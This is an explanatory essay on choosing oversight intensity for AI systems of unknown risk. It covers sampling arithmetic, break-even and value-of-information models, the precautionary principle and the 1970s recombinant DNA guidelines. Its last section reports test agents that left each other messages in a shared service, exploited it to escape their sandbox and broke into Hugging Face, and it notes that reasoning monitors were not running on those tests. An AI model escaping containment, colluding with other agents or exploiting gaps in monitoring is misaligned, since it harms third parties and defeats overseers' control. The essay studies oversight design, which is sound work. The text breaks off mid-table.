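# Setting oversight intensity for an AI system whose risk is unknown

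## Why risk-based oversight is hard to set when the risk is unknown

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does, limiting what it can reach and keeping the means to stop it. Regulators and AI developers mostly agree that riskier systems should get more oversight. That rule is easy to apply to a system whose failures people have counted for years, but much harder to apply to one with new abilities. Most of what people learn about the new system's risk will come from overseeing it, and they have to choose a level of oversight before that learning starts.

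Some of the vocabulary here comes from the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A frontier model is one that is at least as capable as the most advanced AI of its day. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human involvement, using tools and taking actions such as creating files or working on websites. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor harm can both be serious risks.

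### The parts of oversight intensity

Oversight intensity covers how much of a system's activity people or programs check, how closely and quickly they check it, how much they restrict the system's access, and who can stop it. In a hypothetical case, an online shop lets an agent answer customers and issue refunds.

- **Coverage** is the share of the agent's actions that anyone, or any monitoring program, checks at all.
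- **Depth** is how closely they look. A reviewer can glance at the refund amount, or read the whole exchange alongside the customer's account. Depth largely determines recall, the share of harmful actions within the checked activity that the check detects.
- **Speed** is when the check happens: before the refund goes out, a minute later, or at the end of the month.
- **Access limits** fix what the agent can touch. It might have no route to card numbers, or no power to refund more than €100.
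- **Power to stop** is a matter of who may halt the agent, and whether the halt works.

More of one part of oversight doesn't always make up for a lack of another. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define "oversight" more narrowly, as governance and after-the-fact review. They call operational measures before or during use "control", which would include the refund limit and the stop button. They distinguish the two because review after the event can find a failure and help repair it, but preventing one always requires some form of control.

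Live human monitoring also has limits that extra staff can't remove. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection in Manheim and Homewood's example, act too fast for a person to intervene. Others act slowly enough, but nobody can follow what they are doing. When a language model changes the code of a large program, even the program's developers often don't understand the effects. A person who approves decisions the machine has in practice already made adds only the appearance of oversight. The shop could therefore have a human click "approve" on every refund and still catch very few errors.

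### Proportionality, and where it works

Proportionality is the principle that the burden of oversight should match the risk it addresses. The European Union's AI Act applies this principle in Article 14(3), which requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as the international report does (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*).

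The rest of the article requires that the people in charge be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to monitor the system for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, the law also sets how thorough the check must be. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

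These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has its own "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks".

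The American version predates the code. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, endorsed tiers of accountability based on a system's risks and capabilities. One kind of tier depends on whether a system could affect people's safety or rights, and the other depends on how capable the model is. Capability tiers partly address the problem of unknown risk, because a developer can test what a model can do before there is any record of harm.

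Similarly, under Article 14(3), a provider can describe a system's autonomy and intended context before release, because both are largely matters of design. But for a new system, any estimate of the probability of harm may be little better than a guess.

Overseers don't have to guess at a system's risk when they have a record of its failures. Manheim and Homewood point out that automatic flight guidance operates within specified altitudes, speeds and weather, and medical infusion pumps within set doses and flow rates. According to Bengio and colleagues, mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Some AI systems do have a useful record. If a program has sorted the same kind of invoice for three years, and the accounts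 department has logged every error it later found, the department can set a proportionate level of checking. The record loses much of its value if someone swaps in a new model or lets the program pay the invoices.

### The circularity

The shop's agent has no such record. Suppose the shop sees no sign of trouble and reviews 1% of the agent's actions. The reviewers find few problems because they check few actions, but management takes the low count as a sign of low risk. Light oversight then seems proportionate, so the shop continues it, and next month's count is low for the same reason.

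Oversight can be set too low without anyone being dishonest. If a check takes one minute, reviewing 1% of a million actions takes about 170 hours, and reviewing 20% takes more than 3,300. Few managers would pay for the extra hours just because a report found no problems. Many of the harms also fall on third parties, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies may then invest too little in reducing them.

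Suppose that 100 of the million actions are harmful, that reviewers pick actions at random, and that recall is 80%. At 1% coverage, the reviewers have a 0.8% chance of catching any given harmful action (1% times 80%), so they find 0.8 on average. The chance that they find none is 0.992^100, or about 45%. At 20% coverage, they find about 16 on average. The table also includes an agent that is ten times safer.

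| Harmful actions per million | Share reviewed | Found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 | 20% | 16 | below 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.6 | 17% |

Reviewing 20% of the safer agent's work produces twice as many findings as reviewing 1% of the more dangerous agent's work. A manager who compares the raw counts will conclude that the safer agent is the more dangerous one.

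Finding nothing at 1% is still modest evidence that the agent is the safer one. It happens 92% of the time with the safer agent and 45% of the time with the other, so a manager who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour the safer one by about two to one. That is far from enough to conclude that the risk is low.

A rule for raising the level of review doesn't necessarily remove the circularity either. Suppose the shop will review more if its reviewers find three or more harmful actions in a month. If the agent takes a million actions a month, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers check 1% of all actions, they will find three or more harmful ones in only about 5% of months. There is about a 56% chance that the rule never takes effect in a year, during which the agent takes 1,200 harmful actions.

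The shop can estimate the total number of harmful actions by dividing the number its reviewers find by coverage and recall. At 1% coverage and 80% recall, one finding gives an estimate of about 125. The shop knows its coverage because it chose it, but measuring recall takes a set of actions already known to be harmful, and with a new ability there may be no such set. If there are 100 harmful actions and true recall is 10%, reviewers will find 2 of them at 20% coverage. A shop that assumes 80% recall will then estimate the total at 12 or 13.

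Some harms come to light without any review. A customer whose account is empty will complain, but one whose records the agent copied to the wrong place may never find out. Under light oversight, the record of harms is therefore skewed towards those that victims can see, and even those can surface late. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents of rogue behaviour by its AI, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company flagged two new incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Only late discovery is part of this circular problem, but whichever caused the delay, any outside tally of the company's incidents lacked two critical ones for those months.

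Strict oversight also distorts the record. If a person approves every refund before it goes out, few harmful refunds will reach customers, but that low number is poor evidence of how the agent would behave unsupervised. The shop can partly correct for this by counting the refunds its staff refused. Access limits don't allow a similar count, because if the agent can't access card numbers, the shop can't learn what it would do with them.

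### Three kinds of ignorance

"The risk is unknown" can mean at least three different things, and more checking helps with only some of them.

In some cases, the type of harm is known but its rate is not. The shop knows that its agent might show one customer another customer's address, but not how often. Because reviewers know what to look for, checking more interactions, and checking each more closely, improves the estimate fairly directly. Tests before release are a weak substitute. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

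Risk can be unknown because nobody knows whether the system can do the harmful thing at all. Millions of harmless conversations about refunds provide almost no evidence on whether the underlying model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because almost nobody in those conversations tried to get that help. Reviewing 20% of them instead of 1% would not change this. Someone has to test for the ability deliberately, and the test may be inconclusive. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models could give novices this kind of help. The developers had not shown that the models had the ability, and they based the level of protection on what they could not rule out rather than on an estimate of risk.

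Reviewers and test writers look for harms they already have in mind, so they can miss a kind of harm nobody has listed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. Friendliness was unlikely to be on anyone's list of hazards before someone measured its effects. The law has a related gap. Article 14 addresses risks from a system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it is hard to call a harm foreseeable if nobody has thought of it.

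More review by the same people is a poor remedy for unlisted harms. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they distinguish failures that a reviewer misses by mistake from those the reviewer lacks the understanding to recognise. A second look can help with the first kind but not the second. In the terms of the example, recall for the second kind is close to zero, so even 100% coverage would catch almost none of these harms. Access limits and the power to stop the system work better because neither depends on having named the harm in advance. For instance, blocking an agent from sending money abroad prevents every such transfer, including those made for reasons nobody anticipated.

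Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, can miss risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding none does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources.

Systems move between these conditions. Once a new harm appears in an incident report, reviewers can look for it, and the question becomes how often it occurs. A new version of the model can suddenly make it uncertain again what the system is able to do.

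### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face the same problem on a larger scale. Governments may have to make decisions about AI before they have clear evidence of its capabilities and risks, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Acting early may impose needless burdens and entrench measures that prove ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

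Evidence about AI risk lags behind the technology for several reasons. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Developers hold much of the relevant information, including problems during development and internal test results, and keep a good deal of it private. Tests before release also do not reliably predict what happens in use.

The refund agent example suggests that how much we learn by waiting depends on the level of oversight in the meantime. Reviewing 1% of the agent's actions for a year takes 120,000 checks and yields about ten findings. Reviewing 20% for a single month takes 200,000 checks and yields about 16. Both require 12,500 checks per finding, but the heavier review delivers its evidence eleven months sooner, and the agent would take another 1,100 harmful actions in those eleven months.

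That is an argument for a precautionary default, which means starting with stricter oversight and keeping it until evidence shows that less is enough. The argument is strongest when the unknown is a rate, because checking produces the missing evidence. For an unknown ability or an unlisted harm, the shop could pay for all 200,000 checks and learn very little, and its money might be better spent on tests or tighter access. If the agent turns out to be harmless, the shop will have spent most of the 3,300 hours of review learning only that they were unnecessary.

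## Choosing the starting level of oversight

Rough numbers are often enough to tell whether a precautionary default is worth its cost. Suppose a payments company wants an AI agent to maintain the software that moves its clients' money. The company can oversee the agent lightly, by spot-checking changes after they go live, or it can pay engineers to read every change beforehand and block the bad ones.

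### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent causes a major loss in a given quarter, and *L* the size of that loss. Intensive oversight costs an extra *C* per quarter and prevents a share *r* of the expected loss.

Under light oversight the company expects to lose *pL* a quarter. Under intensive oversight it pays *C* and still expects to lose (1 − *r*)*pL*, because the engineers will miss some things. Intensive oversight is cheaper when *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

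*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If *C* is $2m, *L* is $500m and *r* is 0.8, the break-even probability is 2/400, or 0.5%. The company should pay for the engineers if it thinks the chance of a $500m loss is above 0.5% per quarter.

The company can get *C* from a budget, but it has to guess *r* and *L*. *r* depends on how much of the system's work reviewers check, what share of the harmful actions they spot, and whether they can stop those actions. Engineers who read every change and spot 80% of the harmful ones give an *r* of 0.8 only if they can block everything they spot. If *r* is really 0.4, break-even doubles to 1%. If *r* is 0.8 but *L* is really $5bn, break-even drops to 0.05%. A company that leaves its clients' losses out of *L* will set break-even too high. A company that could not survive losing $500m will also set it too high, because the rule counts that loss as no worse than 500 separate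 losses of $1m.

### When the probability is itself a guess

Nobody at the company knows *p*. Suppose its staff can say only that the agent is probably safe, with a quarterly *p* of 0.01%, but that there is a 10% chance it is a dangerous type with a quarterly *p* of 5%. The average is 0.509%, which is slightly above break-even, so on that figure alone the choice is close to a toss-up.

It stops being one if the company can learn which type it has. Assume that the company will use the agent for two quarters, that intensive oversight reveals the type by the end of the first, and that light oversight reveals nothing. The last assumption is nearly true if the only sign of danger under light oversight is the disaster itself. The dangerous type has a 95% chance of getting through a quarter without a disaster, so one such quarter lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous only from 10% to about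 9.5%. Engineers who read every change can learn much faster, because they also see the harmful changes they block.

| Plan | First quarter | Second quarter | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always light | $2.545m | $2.545m | $5.09m |
| Always intensive | $2.509m | $2.509m | $5.02m |
| Intensive first, then adjusted | $2.509m | $0.745m | $3.25m |

In the third plan, there is a 90% chance that the company finds the agent safe, returns to light oversight and expects to lose $0.05m in the second quarter. There is a 10% chance that it finds the agent dangerous, keeps the engineers for $2m and still expects to lose $5m. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected cost of $0.745m.

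The third plan is $1.76m better than permanent intensive oversight, entirely because the company drops reviews it turns out not to need. Starting with intensive oversight as a precaution would be worth almost nothing here if nobody ever relaxed it.

Decision theorists call the $1.76m the value of information: how much better someone expects to do by choosing after learning a fact instead of before. Information has this value only if it could change the choice. It also keeps its value for as long as the agent stays in use, so a long deployment justifies a strict start at much lower odds of danger. With the company's other figures unchanged, intensive oversight is the cheaper start if the chance of the dangerous type is above:

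- 9.8%, for an agent in use for one quarter;
- 5.2%, for two quarters;
- 2.7%, for a year;
- 1.3%, for two years.

These thresholds make the staff's job easier because staff only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 5%, or whatever threshold applies to their case, rather than defend an exact figure such as 10%.

Even if the first quarter of review misclassifies a dangerous agent as safe a fifth of the time, the flexible plan costs $3.61m, well below the alternatives.

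### What reverses the ranking

Starting with intensive oversight can cost more than light oversight if the engineers are slow to learn which type of agent they have. Suppose the chance of the dangerous type is 5%, and the agent will be in use for a year. Light oversight throughout costs $5.19m. Starting with intensive oversight costs $3.45m if the engineers learn the type in one quarter, but $5.31m if they need two. They may never learn it if the harm is one nobody has listed. In the original example, if the company learns nothing in the first quarter, the only remaining saving is the difference between $5.02m and $5.09m, which a 2% rise in the cost of the engineers would eliminate.

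The case for starting strict also weakens if light oversight would reveal the type just as quickly. This could happen if a laboratory test settles the question, or if clients notice and report every small error. In that case, starting light and then adjusting would cost $3.29m, against $3.25m for starting strict. If the chance of danger were 9% instead of 10%, starting light would be cheaper by about $0.16m. The overseer should therefore consider what they would learn under strict oversight that they would not learn under a cheaper level, which may be very little for an unknown ability.

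If the harm is small or easy to undo, starting strict is wasteful. Suppose the company could recover 96% of a mistaken $500m transfer, leaving a net loss of $20m. Break-even rises to 12.5%, above even the dangerous type's 5%. The company would choose light oversight whatever it learned, so the information has no value. A strict first quarter followed by a light one would cost $2.12m, compared with $0.20m for light oversight in both. With these values of *C* and *r*, the same holds for any net loss below $50m.

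### Irreversible steps

In the example so far, the company has to pay for its information. Economists in the 1970s studied a different case, in which information comes with time and the danger is that someone acts before it arrives. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) started from Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a probabilistic matter as certain. They asked what changes when development destroys a natural area for good and the area's future value is unknown. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

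Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is an irreversible step of this kind, because the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $3m a quarter for two quarters and carry the same risks as the payments agent. The average expected harm is $2.545m a quarter, so publishing now has a net value of 2 × $0.455m, or $0.91m. Publishing one quarter later would give half of that, so on averages alone the developer should publish now.

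But suppose that testing during the first quarter would show whether the model is safe. The developer could then publish only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.9 × ($3m − $0.05m), or about $2.66m. This is nearly three times the expected value of publishing immediately, even though that is also positive. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning more favours the choice that keeps options open.

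Reversibility changes the answer. If the developer could offer the model through its own servers and withdraw it later, it would do best to release at once. It would collect the first quarter's $0.455m, learn the type, and continue only if the model is safe, for a total of $3.11m. (This assumes that hosting carries the same benefits and harms as publication, which is generous to publication, since a host can also monitor use.)

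Waiting isn't always worthwhile, even before an irreversible step. If the benefits of publication were above about $4.6m a quarter, waiting a quarter would cost more than the information is worth. And if testing can't reveal the type, waiting just loses the developer $0.455m. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

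### When the irreversibility effect fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, or when benefits rise in proportion to the project's scale, but oversight is usually a matter of degree. *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) reports that some of the conclusions need modifying when developers can choose among many levels of development.

Economists disagree about how widely the irreversibility effect holds. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most of them recognise, in particular wherever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The paper also finds that the effect fails if people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

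Precaution can also be irreversible, and this reason for failure matters more to an overseer. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) credits this objection to Kolstad, Pindyck, and Fisher and Narain, who pointed out that environmental protection involves sunk costs. In the payments example, suppose the engineers insist on a six-month contract. The company learns at the end of the first quarter that its agent is safe, but it has already committed the second $2m. The flexible plan now costs $5.02m, the same as permanent intensive oversight. A company that can hire reviewers by the month therefore has a better reason to start strict than one that has to build a department.

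The effect also depends on where the information comes from. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, as time passes, from learning by doing, as people scale the technology up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up may entrench something dangerous. If only real use would reveal whether the model is safe, holding it back entirely keeps the developer's options open but produces no evidence to guide a later choice. A small release that the developer can withdraw may then be the best start. In the publication example, a trial at a tenth of full scale, followed by publication if the model proves safe, would be worth about $2.70m, slightly more than waiting for a perfect laboratory test. This assumes that a small trial is as informative as a large one, which is doubtful for rare harms.

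### Choosing without probabilities

All of these calculations require a numerical estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous. An overseer who can't make that estimate, or whose colleagues would never agree on one, can use a rule that doesn't require it.

The minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For a single quarter with the payments agent, the worst case under light oversight is that the agent is dangerous, which has an expected cost of $25m. The worst case under intensive oversight costs $7m, so a manager following minimax would choose intensive oversight.

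A manager using minimax regret instead works out how much more each option costs than the best option for each type of agent, then chooses the option whose largest gap is smallest. Intensive oversight wastes $1.96m if the agent is safe, while light oversight leads to $18m in avoidable losses if the agent is dangerous, so this manager would also choose intensive oversight.

The rules lead to the same choice here because the engineers cost little relative to the danger. As that cost rises, the rules lead to different choices. This table gives the highest quarterly cost at which a manager using each rule would still choose intensive oversight for one quarter.

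| Rule | Highest acceptable cost per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with a 10% chance of danger | $2.04m |
| Minimax regret | $10.02m |
| Minimax | $20m |

A manager who follows minimax will pay up to $20m because the rule doesn't count money wasted if the agent is safe. For the same reason, minimax doesn't favor a plan that allows oversight to be relaxed later. Over two quarters, permanent intensive oversight and the flexible plan have the same worst case, $14m. Minimax regret favors the flexible plan, whose largest regret is $1.96m, compared with $3.92m for the permanent plan.

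With either rule, the manager still has to guess which possibilities belong on the list, and the answer depends heavily on the worst of them. If someone persuades the manager that the probability of a major loss could be anything from zero to certainty, the most the manager would pay for oversight rises from $20m to $400m a quarter under minimax, and from about $10m to $200m under minimax regret. An opponent of oversight can lower those figures just as easily by striking the 5% case off the list. Expected value seems the better guide for an overseer who can say even roughly whether the chance of danger is above a threshold. Minimax regret is a reasonable fallback, and it can help show a sceptical colleague how much worse one possible mistake is than the other.

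Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two approaches. Their regulator assigns a probability to the technology being harmful, but doesn't know what the developer will privately learn about it or how far the developer's interests differ from society's. They assume that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it either ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. They look for the policy that does best in the worst case, across everything the developer might learn or want.

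Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. No policy can guarantee a better outcome than that choice would give, since the developer might know nothing more than the regulator. If the developer stays below the cap, society is no worse off on average, because bad news that makes a risk-loving firm hold back gives society even more reason to want restraint. They also prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, this is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through.

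Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), has a similar rule for research and development. The regulator raises its quota when the value of learning more justifies the added risk, and lowers it when its worries grow. This is an argument for an access limit that starts low and changes with the evidence, such as a cap on how many clients the payments agent may serve. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level and enforcement of the first cap to democratic debate.

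### Precautionary principles

Lawyers and policymakers more often argue about starting levels in terms of the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the weak version, a lack of decisive evidence of harm does not justify refusing to regulate. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote similar wording from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. They add that existing theory gives poor guidance on risks that people expect to keep learning about.

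The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version as sensible but rejects the strong one. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) makes the same argument about any attempt to be cautious about everything at once.

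The objection applies to AI oversight. If the payments company has its engineers read every change, an urgent security fix may wait in the queue while thieves exploit the flaw. If a hospital holds back a diagnostic system for a year of checks, it may miss tumours that the system would have found. A strong principle will favour oversight every time if it counts the risks of deployment but leaves out the risks of oversight.

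The philosopher Daniel Steel has replied that the precautionary principle can give clear advice if people apply it consistently. He says any version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm is, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. For example, one version might be that people should significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to catastrophe. Steel's idea of proportionality adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that if several precautions meet that test, people should prefer the effective one that costs least.

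For the payments agent, there may be a plausible route from an unreviewed change to a collapse of the payment system, but none from a day's delay in reviewing changes. In that case, Steel's principle supports review without also forbidding it. If a cap on transfers would prevent the collapse as well as the engineers' review does and costs less, the company should choose the cap. The principle is harder to apply to a system that might speed up vaccine design during a pandemic. Both releasing it and holding it back could plausibly lead to catastrophe, so a version of the principle that requires only a plausible route gives no answer. The overseer would have to demand stronger evidence than plausibility, or look for a precaution that carries neither risk, perhaps giving access only to vaccine laboratories.

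Steel's reply answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, but it leaves a good deal to judgment. "Scientifically plausible" is a low standard, and experts may disagree about whether a given route to disaster from a new AI system meets it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines how the principle in international law applies to existential threats from AI, notes that a Californian bill was meant to address models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill's opponents replied that it would discourage innovation, but nobody had tested the systems that the two sides were arguing about.

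The break-even rule leaves out one defence of the strong principle. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that putting the burden on firms tells them clearly that they must research their products' risks. In the payments example, the type was fixed and the only question was how fast the company would discover it. In practice, that speed depends partly on who bears the delay. A developer that can relax its safeguards only after producing evidence has a reason to produce it, while one that starts with light oversight may prefer not to look. Anthropic took on this burden in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

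### A default that regulators later relaxed

Biologists faced the same choice in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA techniques let them insert a gene from one species into another, usually a bacterium. Some feared they might accidentally make a harmless microbe infectious. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards.

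That request created a circular problem, because assessing the hazards required experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the discussions, asking how anyone could find out the truth "without experimenting" and "without taking a minimum of risk". The scientists chose containment, which meant most of the work would go ahead, but behind barriers.

In February 1975, about 150 people met in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. The statement of the Asilomar Conference called for barriers that match the estimated risk as closely as possible, but said the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Standards of protection were to start high and be adjusted as methods improved and assessments of risk changed. The participants ranked experiments from minimal to high risk, called the rankings interim, and wanted some work, such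 as cloning toxin genes, deferred.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned this into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Three levels of biological containment relied on microbes that could barely survive outside the laboratory. All three used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the middle level required that fewer than one in 100 million of the altered DNA fragments survive in nature. The guidelines set a combination of physical and biological levels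 for each type of experiment they allowed, and prohibited some experiments outright.

Reassuring evidence came quickly. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen. By the following year, scientists had done more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because containment would have kept accidents rare even if the organisms had been dangerous. The biology of K-12 was better evidence, since the strain could not settle in a normal human gut and altered organisms tended to lose out to unaltered ones.

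Some of this evidence was available before the rules existed. The proposed guidelines already cited experiments in which people and calves swallowed K-12 and the bacteria usually failed to colonise them, although the drafters warned against generalising from the results. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not brought in experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The committee could have reduced some of its uncertainty by consulting them.

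The rules changed much more slowly than the evidence. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH had promised frequent revisions without writing down a procedure for making them. A redraft went through two rounds of publication and two public hearings. In one lawsuit, opponents tried to stop a planned government experiment to measure the risk. If they had succeeded, they would have blocked the evidence needed to relax the rules, but the court refused in March 1978.

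Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot give the sequence of changes that followed.

| Date | What the NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for most experiments, exempted those with the least potential hazard, and added a procedure for future revisions |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of the NIH |
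| November 1980 | Lowered physical containment for further types of host cell |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| April 1982 | Reissued the guidelines in revised form, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Once the NIH had a procedure, it revised the guidelines about every three months. The thirty months before that resemble the slow-learning case in the payments example, except that the delay was administrative. If a company learns within one quarter that its agent is safe but needs a year to change its policy, it pays for review during that year as if it had learned nothing. Writing rules for reducing oversight is a separate problem, but a company should consider the cost of not having them when it chooses a starting level.

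Recombinant DNA is a favourable case for a strict start, because the feared harm didn't appear. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had produced millions of recombinant clones and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard. Scientists could also study one well-understood bacterium and apply what they learned to most of the field, whereas a developer that replaces its model every few months may have to redo much of the work. We can't infer from this case that precautionary defaults usually turn out to be unnecessary, or that regulators usually relax them.

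Fredrickson thought the episode had led to "dangerous overreaction", but he still held that uncertainty about risk is a compelling reason for caution and that scientists should respond the same way next time. In 1981 two scientists proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, but the following February the committee that advised the NIH voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory.

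## Overseeing the first tests

A strict starting level of oversight usually applies to a model's release, but the developer's testers run the model before then to find out what it can do. If it can do something dangerous, it may do it during the test. The biologists of the 1970s put their barriers around the experiments themselves. When OpenAI tested two models' hacking ability in July 2026, it had fewer safeguards around the tests than around its products, and the models broke into another company's computers.

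### Why a test is an exposure

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new model can break into computer systems, using the version meant for customers. The model will refuse many of the tasks, and filters will stop others. If the model could solve 30% of the tasks but refusals and filters stop nine attempts in ten, the testers will record a score of 3%. That score understates what a criminal could do after stealing the model's weights or finding a way around the filters.

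To measure a model's full ability, testers turn off its filters and reduce its refusals. They also give it tools, allow it more working time than a customer would get, and run many copies at once. These changes improve the measurement but make the model more dangerous to anyone it can reach. Testers also make them when they know least about the model, because the main evidence will come from the tests themselves.

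Testers don't have to drop every safeguard to see what a model can do. Only safeguards that change what the model does, or what it can reach, are likely to hide an ability. A monitor that only raises an alarm will hide very little, unless the model behaves differently when it detects monitoring.

| Safeguard | Does it hide the ability? | OpenAI's tests in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and cautious instructions | Often | Reduced or off |
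| Isolation from the internet | Only where a task needs outside access | On, but a shared service offered a way out |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Very little, if it only raises alarms | Not running on these tests |
| Staff who can stop a run | No | Available, but they had let an earlier run continue |

OpenAI had a good reason for the first row. The third row is harder to justify.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

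The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report from that August, the agents ran without the company's production filters, production instructions or "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Some had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it had also reduced the models' refusals of hacking tasks.

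The agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers, with no direct access to the internet. They could install software through an internal OpenAI service that many agents shared. Agents found a way to leave each other messages in this service and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then used login details that people had left exposed online, along with further flaws, to get into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

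OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had prioritized frontier training and internal deployment because it considered them the riskiest work, since they can combine advanced abilities with tools and access to sensitive systems and networks.

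That ranking was reasonable if the sandbox worked, because a test that can't reach anything outside it seems to need less monitoring. But monitoring the agents was one of the best ways to find out whether they were isolated. Like the shop that reviews 1% of its refunds, OpenAI focused its monitoring where it already believed the risk was, so it was less likely to learn that it was wrong about the rest.

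### Four signals

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board and of what the agents' messages meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
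| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
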